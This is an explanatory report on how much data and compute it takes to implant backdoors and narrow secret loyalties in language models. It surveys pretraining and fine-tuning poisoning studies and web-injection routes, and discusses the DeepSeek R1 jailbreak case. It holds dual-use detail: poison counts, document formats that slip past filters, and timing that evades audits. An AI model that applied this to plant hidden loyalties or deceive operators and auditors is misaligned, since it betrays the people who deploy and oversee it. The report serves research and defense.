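# The compute and data cost of implanting backdoors and narrow loyalties in language models

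## What is implanted, and how its cost is counted

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers (the model's parameters, or weights) until the predictions fit a large body of example text. Anyone who can influence the training can therefore influence the behaviour, and can do so in a way that stays hidden most of the time. A backdoor is behaviour that is trained into the model and appears only under a hidden condition, called the trigger. What the model does when triggered is called the payload.

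Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call a model secretly loyal when its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without operators, auditors or users knowing. The principal could be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. The compute and data needed to implant such behaviour affect who could attempt it and how small a trace a defender has to look for.

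### Backdoors, narrow loyalties and broad loyalties

The simplest case is a backdoor with a fixed trigger. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, give the examples of a model that writes insecure code after it sees a certain phrase and an autonomous drone that fails to engage targets that carry a particular visual marker. The implanter chooses both the trigger and the payload in advance, and the model only has to learn the link between them.

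A narrow loyalty has a less specific trigger than a backdoor, and a less specific behaviour. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, imagines a model loyal to Kim Jong Un that stays helpful and harmless on 99% of queries, but nudges the user toward Pyongyang's framing whenever a conversation touches on the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy or sanctions. No single phrase triggers the nudges, and the model has to fit each one to the conversation. Lamerton and Roger (2026) built the first experimental models of this type. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, their paper, defines the behaviour statistically. Outputs favouring the principal must become measurably more probable than in the original model, and only under the activation condition. The model must also not reveal the loyalty, and the behaviour must do harm when active. An auditor can test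 this definition by counting outputs, without a theory of what the model "wants".

A model with a broad loyalty decides when and how to help its principal. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* gives the example of a hidden goal to advance one person's interests and spread the same loyalty to other powerful AI systems. This goal doesn't need a password to activate it. Such a model might do nothing suspicious for months.

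Kwon and colleagues classify all of these along two dimensions, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. Activation breadth ranges from a narrow trigger defined by the attacker to the model continuously assessing context. Action breadth ranges from one pre-specified act to actions the model chooses itself. A fixed-trigger backdoor is low on both, a broad loyalty is high on both, and narrow loyalties fall in between. A password that unlocks open-ended scheming is narrow in activation but broad in action, while a political slant in every answer is the reverse. Banerjee and Aarne consider such a slant the least worrying form of subversion, because evaluators can find it just by asking political questions repeatedly.

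Forethought's definition also requires that somebody intentionally caused the loyalty. In July 2025 xAI's model Grok 4 turned out to consult Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions, and the company said it had not intended this. The definition would exclude that case, even though the behavior looks much like an intentional loyalty from the outside.

As Banerjee points out, published experiments cover only part of the range of possible implants, and the broadest, which worry him most, are the least studied. *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs* examines whether further training can extend the range of actions of Lamerton and Roger's models. There is disagreement about whether broader implants require more data and compute. One view is that a loyalty must require more than a trigger, because the training data has to teach a disposition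 that generalises to situations not in the data. The opposing view is that a pretrained model has already learned who a famous principal is, what that principal wants and how a discreet partisan behaves, so the implanter needs to supply only the condition and the switch of allegiance. Banerjee and Aarne add that the same poisoned data that produces a simple bias in a weak model might produce strategic behaviour in a stronger one. If so, the resources needed to implant a broad loyalty depend on the model as much as on the training data.

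### Pretraining, fine-tuning and LoRA

Developers train a model in stages, starting with pretraining, which uses most of the text. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, leading models have upwards of a trillion parameters and learn from tens of trillions of tokens. A token is the unit of text a model reads, often a short word or part of a longer one. Post-training then shapes the model into an assistant, using much smaller datasets. Much of it is fine-tuning, which means further training of an already trained model. Someone can implant a backdoor or narrow loyalty at either stage, but the two stages require very different amounts of compute and data.

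Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the cheaper alternative that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. For a matrix W, LoRA uses

W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a constant and B and A are two thin matrices. If W has d rows and d columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. The number r is the rank, and the implanter (or any other user) chooses it. Each thin matrix holds d × r numbers, so the whole update takes 2dr.

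If d = 4,096 and r = 16, the full matrix holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers, and the LoRA update holds 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072, or 1/128 as many. A lower rank shrinks the update further. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of an 11,008 by 4,096 matrix from LLaMA2-7B, where rank 4 needs 60,416 trained numbers instead of 45,088,768. Hu and colleagues cut the number of trained parameters for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, by a factor of up to 10,000.

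LoRA helps small operators most by saving memory. Training software stores several extra numbers for each weight it adjusts, and LoRA adjusts few weights. The survey cites a comparison on LLaMA2-7B in which full fine-tuning needed about 60 gigabytes of memory and LoRA needed about 23, which just fits on a single RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card with 24 gigabytes.

A LoRA update is small, but it probably has enough capacity to hold a backdoor. Thinking Machines varied the rank from 1 to 512 on ordinary training tasks and found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, but fell behind once the data exceeded the capacity of the added matrices. A few thousand poisoned conversations are a small dataset by that standard. These experiments did not involve backdoors, so they don't prove that LoRA can hold one.

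### From poisoned examples to dollars

Researchers report costs in six units, and no two of them measure the same thing.

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples | Documents or conversations added to teach the hidden behaviour | Their length, and how often training repeats them |
| Tokens | Text processed in training, repeats included | The size of the model |
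| Gradient steps | Updates to the weights, each based on one batch of text | The size of the batch |
| FLOP | Single arithmetic operations | How well the hardware is used |
| GPU-hours | Time on one graphics processor | Which processor, and its price |
| Dollars | Usually the rental of processors | Staff, failed runs, writing and checking the data |

Training compute can be estimated from the amount of text using a rule of thumb from Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, that training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open coding model, breaks down this figure. In the forward pass, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to reduce the error, takes 4 FLOP because it computes two sets of gradients. It takes 2 FLOP to find how each weight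 should change and 2 to pass the error signal back to the previous layer.

Training a model with N parameters takes about 6 × N × tokens floating-point operations. Many papers give only the number of steps and the batch size, in which case the total is about 6 × N × tokens per step × steps. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses this form to compare training runs of different sizes.

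The rule leaves out the compute used by attention, which compares each token with earlier ones. *CWM* gives this extra compute as 6 × context length × width × layers for each token. For a model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context length of 4,096 tokens, this adds about 8%. At eight times that context length it adds about 60%, so the rule is more accurate for short poisoned conversations than for very long documents.

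LoRA reduces the 6 FLOP per parameter to nearly 4. The original weights are fixed, so training doesn't compute gradients for them, which removes two of the backward FLOP. The other two remain because the error signal must still pass back through the fixed weights to reach LoRA's small matrices in earlier layers. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) counts 4 FLOP per original parameter plus 6 per added one, but there are too few added parameters to change the total much. *DATE-LM* (2025) also gets 4 by assuming that LoRA's backward pass takes as much compute as its forward pass. Hugging Face's guide *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that LoRA uses about 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning.

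That ratio holds per token, and a LoRA run may need more tokens or steps to learn the same thing. In the curriculum-learning experiment, the extra steps offset much of the saving. At rank 8, LoRA took 1.56 times as many steps as full fine-tuning to bring a 0.6-billion-parameter model to the same level of skill, and used 95% of the compute. At rank 64, it took 1.13 times as many steps and used 85% of the compute. Each figure comes from one run, so the exact ratios deserve little weight.

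Clock time is an even looser measure, because it also depends on hardware and software. *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (2025) finds that LoRA theoretically needs roughly two units of compute per layer, against three for full fine-tuning, but as its title suggests, this does not necessarily make LoRA faster. The LoRA survey reports a run 1.9 times faster, more than the roughly 1.5 times those figures imply.

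To turn FLOP into GPU-hours, one divides by the speed that the processor really achieves, which is its peak speed times its utilisation:

GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Nvidia's H100, a widely rented data-centre processor, has a peak of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, one GPU-hour yields about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. Fine-tuning a model of 7 billion parameters with LoRA on 10 million tokens takes 4 × 7 billion × 10 million = 2.8 × 10^17 FLOP, or about 12 minutes on one H100 at that utilisation. An inefficient job that reaches only 10% would need 47 minutes. An estimate of GPU-hours that doesn't state the utilisation can therefore be several times too high or too low.

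Stating costs in dollars adds more uncertainty because GPU rental prices vary. On November 28, 2026, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100 at $2.95 per GPU-hour, so the 12-minute example would cost under 60 cents. Six weeks earlier, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) had reported $2.74 for completed rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. FLOP are the better unit for comparing studies from different years, since they do not depend on rental prices.

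### Outsiders, insiders and publishers

Which of these units matters depends on the implanter's access to the developer. An outsider can only add data, by placing text on public websites or in code repositories and hoping that a developer collects it for pretraining. Banerjee and Aarne describe a successful case from 2025, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public repositories, the text ended up in the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. The outsider needs no access to the company but cannot control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect.

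The outsider also pays nothing for compute, because the developer pays for the training and would have run it anyway. The outsider does have to keep the poison count low, because every extra document takes work to write and place, and gives a filter another chance to detect the attack. Poison share is a poor guide to this effort, since a thousand poisoned documents take the same amount of writing whether they are 10% of a set of ten thousand or one millionth of a set of a billion.

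An insider who controls the whole training run is limited by compute rather than by the number of poisoned examples they can supply. So is a publisher, meaning someone who downloads an open model, fine-tunes it and releases the altered version under a harmless description. Either can write as many poisoned examples as they like, or have another model generate them, then mix them with clean ones in any ratio and repeat them at will. An insider must also consider the attention that an unexplained training job might attract inside a company. Banerjee thinks company leaders and states are best placed to implant a backdoor this way. Senior staff have direct access to the training systems and can bypass monitoring, and he expects several states to gain covert insiders.

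Some implanters fit neither of these two roles. Banerjee and Aarne hold that poisoning post-training data mostly requires an insider, but they note that if the developer trains on user feedback, outsiders could coax a deployed model into slanted answers and reward them with a "thumbs up". Someone who can edit a fine-tuning dataset but not launch a run has an insider's access and still has to count examples. An attacker might also train a poisoned copy elsewhere and replace the genuine weights with it, in which case the attacker bears the full cost of the fine-tuning.

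### Three questions to ask of a reported cost

A team that trains on 50,000 poisoned examples and gets a working backdoor has shown that 50,000 are enough, but 500 might have been enough too. Only a series of runs that reduces the number until the backdoor fails can provide evidence about the minimum, and even then the interpretation depends on what else changed between runs. Lamerton and Roger, for instance, varied the share of poisoned examples in the training data but kept the number of times the model saw a poisoned example near 48,000, so their series tests dilution and doesn't give a minimum count.

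Studies define success differently. Some look for an exact string in the output, which is mostly unambiguous. Others ask a second model to judge whether an answer favours the principal, and the judge makes mistakes. The threshold also matters, since a payload that appears in half of all triggered conversations may be enough for one purpose and useless for another. The choice of test prompts matters too, because success on prompts that resemble the training data takes less data and compute than success on new ones.

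A backdoor study also needs to measure false activation, in which the payload appears without the trigger, because a model that misbehaves on every prompt has a perfect activation rate but no real backdoor. The demanding test uses near misses, such as a similar phrase or the right situation with the wrong politician. Training a model to ignore near misses usually takes extra clean examples, so a study that skips this test may also understate how much data the backdoor needs. Small samples are misleading because zero false activations in 100 trials is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%. In a service that handles a million conversations a day, that rate would produce 30,000 false activations a day that somebody could notice.

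## Pretraining experiments with a fixed number of poisoned documents

Before 2025, researchers studying how much text an outsider must place on the web to plant a backdoor usually measured it as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the data. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, so 0.1% came to 100 million poisoned tokens. Three of their four implants were backdoors, which used a trigger to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its own prompt (which may contain confidential instructions) or comply with a harmful request. The fourth had no trigger and biased the model toward one product over a rival, or toward a false fact.

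The team then used clean data to turn the poisoned models into chatbots, first fine-tuning them on good answers and then applying preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The gibberish backdoor survived and worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts. The prompt-repeating backdoor and the tilted preferences also survived. The harmful-request backdoor did not survive. Its trigger still garbled many answers but didn't make them measurably less safe. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the gibberish experiment with smaller shares of poisoned data. The backdoor clearly survived at 0.001%, or one million tokens, but not at 0.0001%.

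Every model in this study was trained on the same amount of text, so 0.1% was also the same number of poisoned tokens for every model. The results therefore can't show whether the share or the count mattered. For a large developer's model trained on 10 trillion tokens, an attacker who needs a 0.1% share has to place 10 billion tokens, or about 6 million documents of 1,680 tokens each, whereas a few hundred documents might be enough if the attacker only needs a fixed count.

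### 72 models with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while the clean data grew with the model, to separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio that gets the best model out of a fixed amount of compute. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. The team also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount of text, and ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

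The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. The last column below comes from charts published by Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Rise in perplexity late in training |
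|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n)

If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Random text has a far higher perplexity than prose because nothing in it helps to predict the next token. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 ordinary text excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the average perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as noticeable degradation. In the successful runs, perplexity ended more than 200 higher with the trigger than without it. Without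 the trigger, it stayed low throughout.

This measure isn't an activation rate, which makes it harder to compare data and compute requirements across studies. A few extremely garbled outputs can raise the average as much as many mildly garbled ones, so readers can't tell from a rise of 400 how often the payload appeared.

The team chose gibberish because, unlike most other payloads, it can be tested in a model that has only been through pretraining. A model without safety training will continue a harmful text whether or not it has a backdoor, so compliance with harmful requests isn't evidence of a backdoor until the model has been trained to refuse. Anthropic gives insecure code as another example of a payload that can be measured reliably only after fine-tuning. With gibberish, the team could test each model at regular intervals during training and skip the later stages.

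A larger model reads more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but it also learns more from each example, which might offset the dilution. The runs with half and double the usual text help to separate these effects, because they vary the amount of clean text fourfold while model size stays the same. In both the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models, the backdoor still appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents, so dilution itself seems to have been weak, at least over that range.

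Since 100 documents failed and 250 worked, the minimum for this payload lies between those numbers. In the charts, perplexity began to climb after the 7-billion and 13-billion models had seen about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, while the 600-million model needed 150 or more. This is weak evidence for the minimum, because a run with only 150 documents would spread them over the whole of training and might still fail. "Near-constant" is a fair description of the results, and if anything the larger models needed slightly fewer documents.

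Few teams could repeat this experiment. Training the 72 models took about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, estimated at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. This would take roughly 175,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation and cost about half a million dollars at the late-November 2026 rental price.

### Spacing, density and decay

Souly and colleagues tested a second payload with less compute by continuing the training of Pythia 6.9B, an open model with published intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training). The new payload made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. This is a more demanding test than gibberish because the model has to keep producing coherent text.

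In one set of runs, the team trained models for 300 steps and varied the poison share from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar activation rates, whatever the share. The team saw the same pattern in fine-tuning.

Other runs varied how the poison was distributed. Pythia trains on batches of 1,024 text sequences and updates its weights once per batch. The team poisoned every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch, with poisoned examples making up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch. The spacing between poisoned batches made little difference, but the model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor when they made up a larger share of each poisoned batch.

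Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor. Each weight update uses about 100 poisoned examples at 10% density and about 500 at 50%, so denser batches would use more poisoned examples to reach that number of steps. They did not test this hypothesis directly.

If the hypothesis is right, an outsider's scattered documents are more efficient than an insider's concentrated batches. Pythia's full training run had 143,000 batches, so 250 documents scattered at random would almost all land in separate batches and get their own updates. The Pythia counts also wouldn't show the minimum number of poisoned sequences needed. In one test, the model learned the switch after four fully poisoned batches, or 4,096 sequences, but it might have learned it from far fewer if they had been spread out.

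The four-batch test gave the same result at three checkpoints, about a quarter of the way through training, halfway and near the end, when the team held the learning rate (the size of each weight update) constant. The amount of clean text the model had already trained on made no visible difference. However, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that, in experiments with gibberish, sensitivity to poison depended on how far training had progressed as well as on model size. Those experiments set the poison as a share of tokens, so they don't directly contradict the Pythia result, but they are a reason not to assume that the count is the same in every setting.

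Clean training after the poison slowly weakens the backdoor. In one run, the team inserted five fully poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's training and finished the schedule with clean text. The activation rate fell roughly logarithmically, quickly at first and then more slowly, and the backdoor still partly worked at the end. In longer runs, three different poison mixtures each produced an activation rate near 100%, and these rates then fell at different speeds. One fell faster than another at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. The team declined to draw a general rule from only three mixtures.

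The 72-model experiment doesn't fill this gap, because its training data included poisoned documents until the end of the run. If an attacker's documents all came early, the backdoor would have to survive a long stretch of training on clean text. But early poisoning also helps the attacker, because an auditor who tests phrases similar to the trigger is less likely to catch an old implant than a recent one. Such phrases sometimes set off the backdoor right after the Pythia model had learned it, but clean training soon corrected this.

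### Getting documents into a training set

The number of poisoned documents does not measure the work of getting them into the training data. Anthropic considers this the attacker's main constraint, and points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned page could simply make that page longer.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, estimated that control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images, would have cost $60. Some image datasets, including this one, are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of those addresses belong to expired domains, and whoever buys a domain controls what later users receive. The $60 figure applies poorly to language models, though it is often cited in discussions of them, because developers usually take pretraining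 text from stored snapshots of the web, which buying a domain doesn't alter. Six of the image datasets have also since published checksums that reveal a changed picture.

For text, Carlini and colleagues studied Wikipedia. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but training sets use periodic snapshots, and a bad edit that is live when a snapshot is taken stays in that snapshot even if it is later reverted. Without making any edits, the researchers estimated from past records that an attacker could get changes into 6.5% of English articles if editing limits and bans did not stop them. Zhang and colleagues combined this estimate with Wikipedia's 4.3% share of their dataset and concluded that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of it. This figure depends heavily on the dataset. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports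 that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer open collection.

Graf and colleagues estimated the cost of a broader route, which is public comments on web pages. They inserted poisoned comments into stored copies of pages and ran the copies through an open pipeline for preparing training data. Only 3.4% of pages had comments at all. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that remained passed the filters for format, language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training set is the product:

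0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, getting 250 documents into the final dataset would require attempts on about 190,000 pages, and the paper gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comment section, so only about 6,000 comments would be posted. The estimate assumes the attacker can post on every page that has a comment section. Logins, spam filters and moderators would increase the number of pages the attacker has to try.

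The estimate also treats a page with one poisoned comment as equal to one of Souly and colleagues' documents. This is generous to the attacker, because the comments averaged 37.5 words, a small fraction of 1,680 tokens. Gibberish, the payload with the best-measured count, is one of the easier payloads to clean out of a dataset. If a developer has a language model rewrite web text before training on it, the rewriting removes the gibberish, while about two-thirds of the claims meant to shift a model's preferences survive.

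The evidence is much weaker for the best-known report of poison in a commercial model, the DeepSeek R1 case. Banerjee and Aarne present it as a successful attack, citing a blog post by Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025), *Poison in the Pipeline*. According to the post, R1 dropped its restrictions when a user asked it, with web search off, to follow Pliny's example. Figueroa and Pliny infer that R1's training data included Pliny's public collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

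This is plausible, but the post doesn't establish it. The authors did not examine R1's training data or report testing the same request on a comparable model that had never seen the collection. R1 could have learned about Pliny from social media, or it might have complied with a similar request that named nobody. The post offers Figueroa's own message on X as confirmation.

The case also doesn't provide a count of poisoned documents, because the post doesn't establish which files entered the training set, how many copies of them existed elsewhere on the web, or how often training repeated them.

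### Harder payloads and later training

Souly and colleagues did not put their 72 models through post-training. In their one test of later training, they fine-tuned poisoned Pythia models on 2,000 examples in which a user asks a question in German and the model answers in English. The backdoor's activation rate fell almost to zero, whether or not the model had first learned to follow instructions. However, these examples train directly against the payload. A developer who doesn't know the payload would include such examples only by luck, or because ordinary safety training happens to cover it.

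In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder payload and more extensive later training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. This later training combined fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at practice tasks. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a script chosen by the attacker. One version of the backdoor used a rare string as its trigger, and the other used a kind of file path that would occur naturally on the target's machines.

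With 0.1% poisoned data, the file-path backdoor in the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of triggered prompts, and in 50.9% of single attempts. The rates for the rare-string backdoor were much lower, at 10.5% and 1.8%. After post-training, false activations occurred in no more than 0.06% of outputs for either version.

This backdoor survived clean post-training, and the first stage, fine-tuning, made it work more often. After pretraining alone, the file-path version worked on about 30% of prompts, again counting a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts worked. That rose to 92% after fine-tuning and barely changed in the two later stages. Hu and colleagues attribute the increase to the pretrained model not yet having learned the conversation format in which they tested it.

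The team also tested smaller amounts of poisoned data. The poisoned documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 0.1% of the 100 billion training tokens is about 500,000 documents.

| Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Parameters | Trigger | Prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50,000 | 4 billion | File path | 0% |
| 2,500 | 500,000 | 4 billion | Rare string | 1.4% |
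| 50,000 | 10 million | 0.6 billion | Rare string | 0.6% |
| 50,000 | 10 million | 1.7 billion | Rare string | 20.8% |
| 50,000 | 10 million | 4 billion | Rare string | 0.8% |
| 500,000 | 100 million | 4 billion | Rare string | 10.5% |
| 500,000 | 100 million | 4 billion | File path | 92.7% |

The documents in the first row were about an eighth as long as those in Souly and colleagues' experiment. 250 of them contain fewer tokens than the 100 documents that failed there, so the first row doesn't refute the 250-document result. The second row is a better comparison because its 2,500 documents contain slightly more tokens than the 250 that reliably produced gibberish. Even so, the payload appeared in only 0.07% of single attempts. Implanting a specific command that survives post-training therefore takes much more poison than producing gibberish in a raw pretrained model, whether poison is measured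 in documents or tokens.

How much more is unclear. For the file-path trigger in the 4-billion-parameter model, the team tested only 250 and about 500,000 documents, so 500,000 isn't a measured minimum. The three runs with 50,000 documents ended at 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, with no clear trend, so they don't settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for this payload. Each was a single run, and repeated runs in this study varied widely. At the full dose, the file-path backdoor in the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24% to 84% depending on the random seed.

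The form of the poisoned documents mattered as much as the amount. Documents that stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose led to the 92.7%, while documents that imitated conversations led to 3.2%. A filter that looks for chat transcripts in web text would catch the less effective, conversational documents.

Results also conflict on whether larger models are more vulnerable after post-training. When Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the same amount of text for each model, the file-path backdoor rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7% as model size increased. Graf and colleagues found the reverse when they poisoned models of up to 1.3 billion parameters to prefer one company over another. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the shift, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Their poison had no trigger,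 so fine-tuning may have had more opportunity to overwrite it. A narrow loyalty resembles both cases because it is a preference that appears under a particular condition.

Neither 2026 study trained a model with more than the 13 billion parameters used in the 2025 experiment, and leading models are far larger. Hu and colleagues needed four and a half days on 16 Nvidia H200 processors to pretrain one 4-billion-parameter model, and a series of test runs at the size of a leading model would cost more than any outside research group could pay. To avoid this cost, Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers add harmless backdoors, at several different doses, to the large training runs they are carrying out anyway, and check at the end which ones survived.

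## Fine-tuning experiments that count the poisoned examples

Fine-tuning runs are short, so researchers can repeat them with fewer and fewer poisoned examples until the backdoor fails. The thresholds found this way range from about 30 to about 1,000 poisoned examples. They matter most for someone who can slip examples into a fine-tuning set but doesn't control the training, such as a contractor who writes training data.

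### A hundred times more clean data

Souly and colleagues tested whether more clean data protects a model against a fixed number of poisoned examples in fine-tuning, as they had for pretraining. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta that normally refuses harmful requests. The backdoor was meant to make it comply with them. The fine-tuning sets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the team trained five models for each combination of poisoned and clean data. Each poisoned example came with one clean example of a refusal, so the number of examples added to teach the backdoor was twice the poison count.

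The activation rate depended almost entirely on the poison count. The team summarised the results with a fitted curve. For a fine-tuning set of n examples, p of them poisoned, it gives

activation rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^p)

As p grows, 0.86^p shrinks toward zero and the activation rate rises toward 86%. On this curve, an activation rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The difference is small because the number of poisoned examples needed grows only with the logarithm of log n. Increasing the set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies log n by 5/3, which raises the number needed by log(5/3) ÷ log(1/0.86), or between three and four.

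These numbers come from a fitted curve, which is weaker evidence than a measured threshold. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same runs, and that small changes to the data could produce a different one. The ceiling of 86% is also too low for at least one model, which complied with 96% of triggered requests after training on 100 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000. That model also complied with 7% of harmful requests containing a phrase that looked similar to the trigger, but refused all those with neither phrase.

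The team repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that customers can fine-tune through a paid service without seeing its weights. The amount of clean data again had little effect, but GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama. OpenAI doesn't publish how its service trains the model, so the reason for this difference is unclear.

The clearest measured threshold comes from a second payload on GPT-3.5-turbo, a switch from English to German that the team had also tested in pretraining. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the activation rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. In the largest dataset, 90 examples are 0.09% of the data. Most results at that size come from a single run because each run was expensive.

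The learning rate had a much larger effect than the clean data. In sets of 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% activation fell from 90 to 20 as the team raised the learning rate sixteenfold. A contractor who poisons a dataset usually can't choose the learning rate and may not know it, so a count measured at one rate poorly predicts how many poisoned examples another developer's run would need.

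All of these counts are for poisoned examples shuffled evenly among the clean ones. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed mostly erased the backdoor. When they put it at the end, 100 poisoned examples were enough to implant the backdoor but 20 were not. The clean examples that came first had made the backdoor harder to learn, and the effect was stronger with 10,000 of them than with 1,000. The team had no good explanation for this. The result is an exception to the rule that clean data hardly matters, although real fine-tuning sets are normally shuffled.

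Fine-tuning on German questions with English answers, which nearly removed this payload from Pythia, also weakened it in GPT-3.5-turbo. In models that had learned the payload from 90 or 180 poisoned examples, about 100 of these clean examples brought the activation rate below 30%, though not to zero.

Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found a similar threshold when the payload was a single word of agreement. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, of which 5 to 250 were poisoned. For GPT-3.5-turbo, they used up to 400 poisoned examples. With about 50 or more poisoned examples, the models produced the word on nearly every triggered prompt, whatever the size of the dataset or model. In a variant with no harmful prompts in the training data, the threshold was about 150.

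The threshold in this experiment depends on how success is defined. The test prompts were harmful requests, and after agreeing, the Llama models complied in 60% to 80% of cases, while GPT-3.5-turbo stopped after the one word of agreement. Both kinds of model have a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples if the payload is that word, but GPT-3.5-turbo has no threshold within the range that Tan and colleagues tested if the payload is harmful compliance.

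Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, report that about 32 poisoned examples were enough to backdoor a safety classifier at every training-set size they tried. They needed about eight times as many when the classifier also had to distinguish the trigger from near misses.

### 161 runs on one agent

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest threshold. The paper considers a publisher who releases an open model for use as an agent. The payload was an extra tool call, in this case a command the user had not requested, which the agent made alongside the correct call. With 3,181 poisoned and 3,181 clean examples, the backdoor worked on at least 99.6% of triggered requests in models of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

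To find out how much of that data was necessary, the team trained Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, 161 times with LoRA. They varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean examples from 795 to 3,181, with four random seeds for each combination near the threshold. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests.

A series like this is practical only in fine-tuning. The largest runs took about 25 minutes on four Nvidia A100 GPUs, so training all 161 models took at most about 270 GPU-hours. The 72 models in the main pretraining experiment would take roughly 175,000 GPU-hours on the newer H100.

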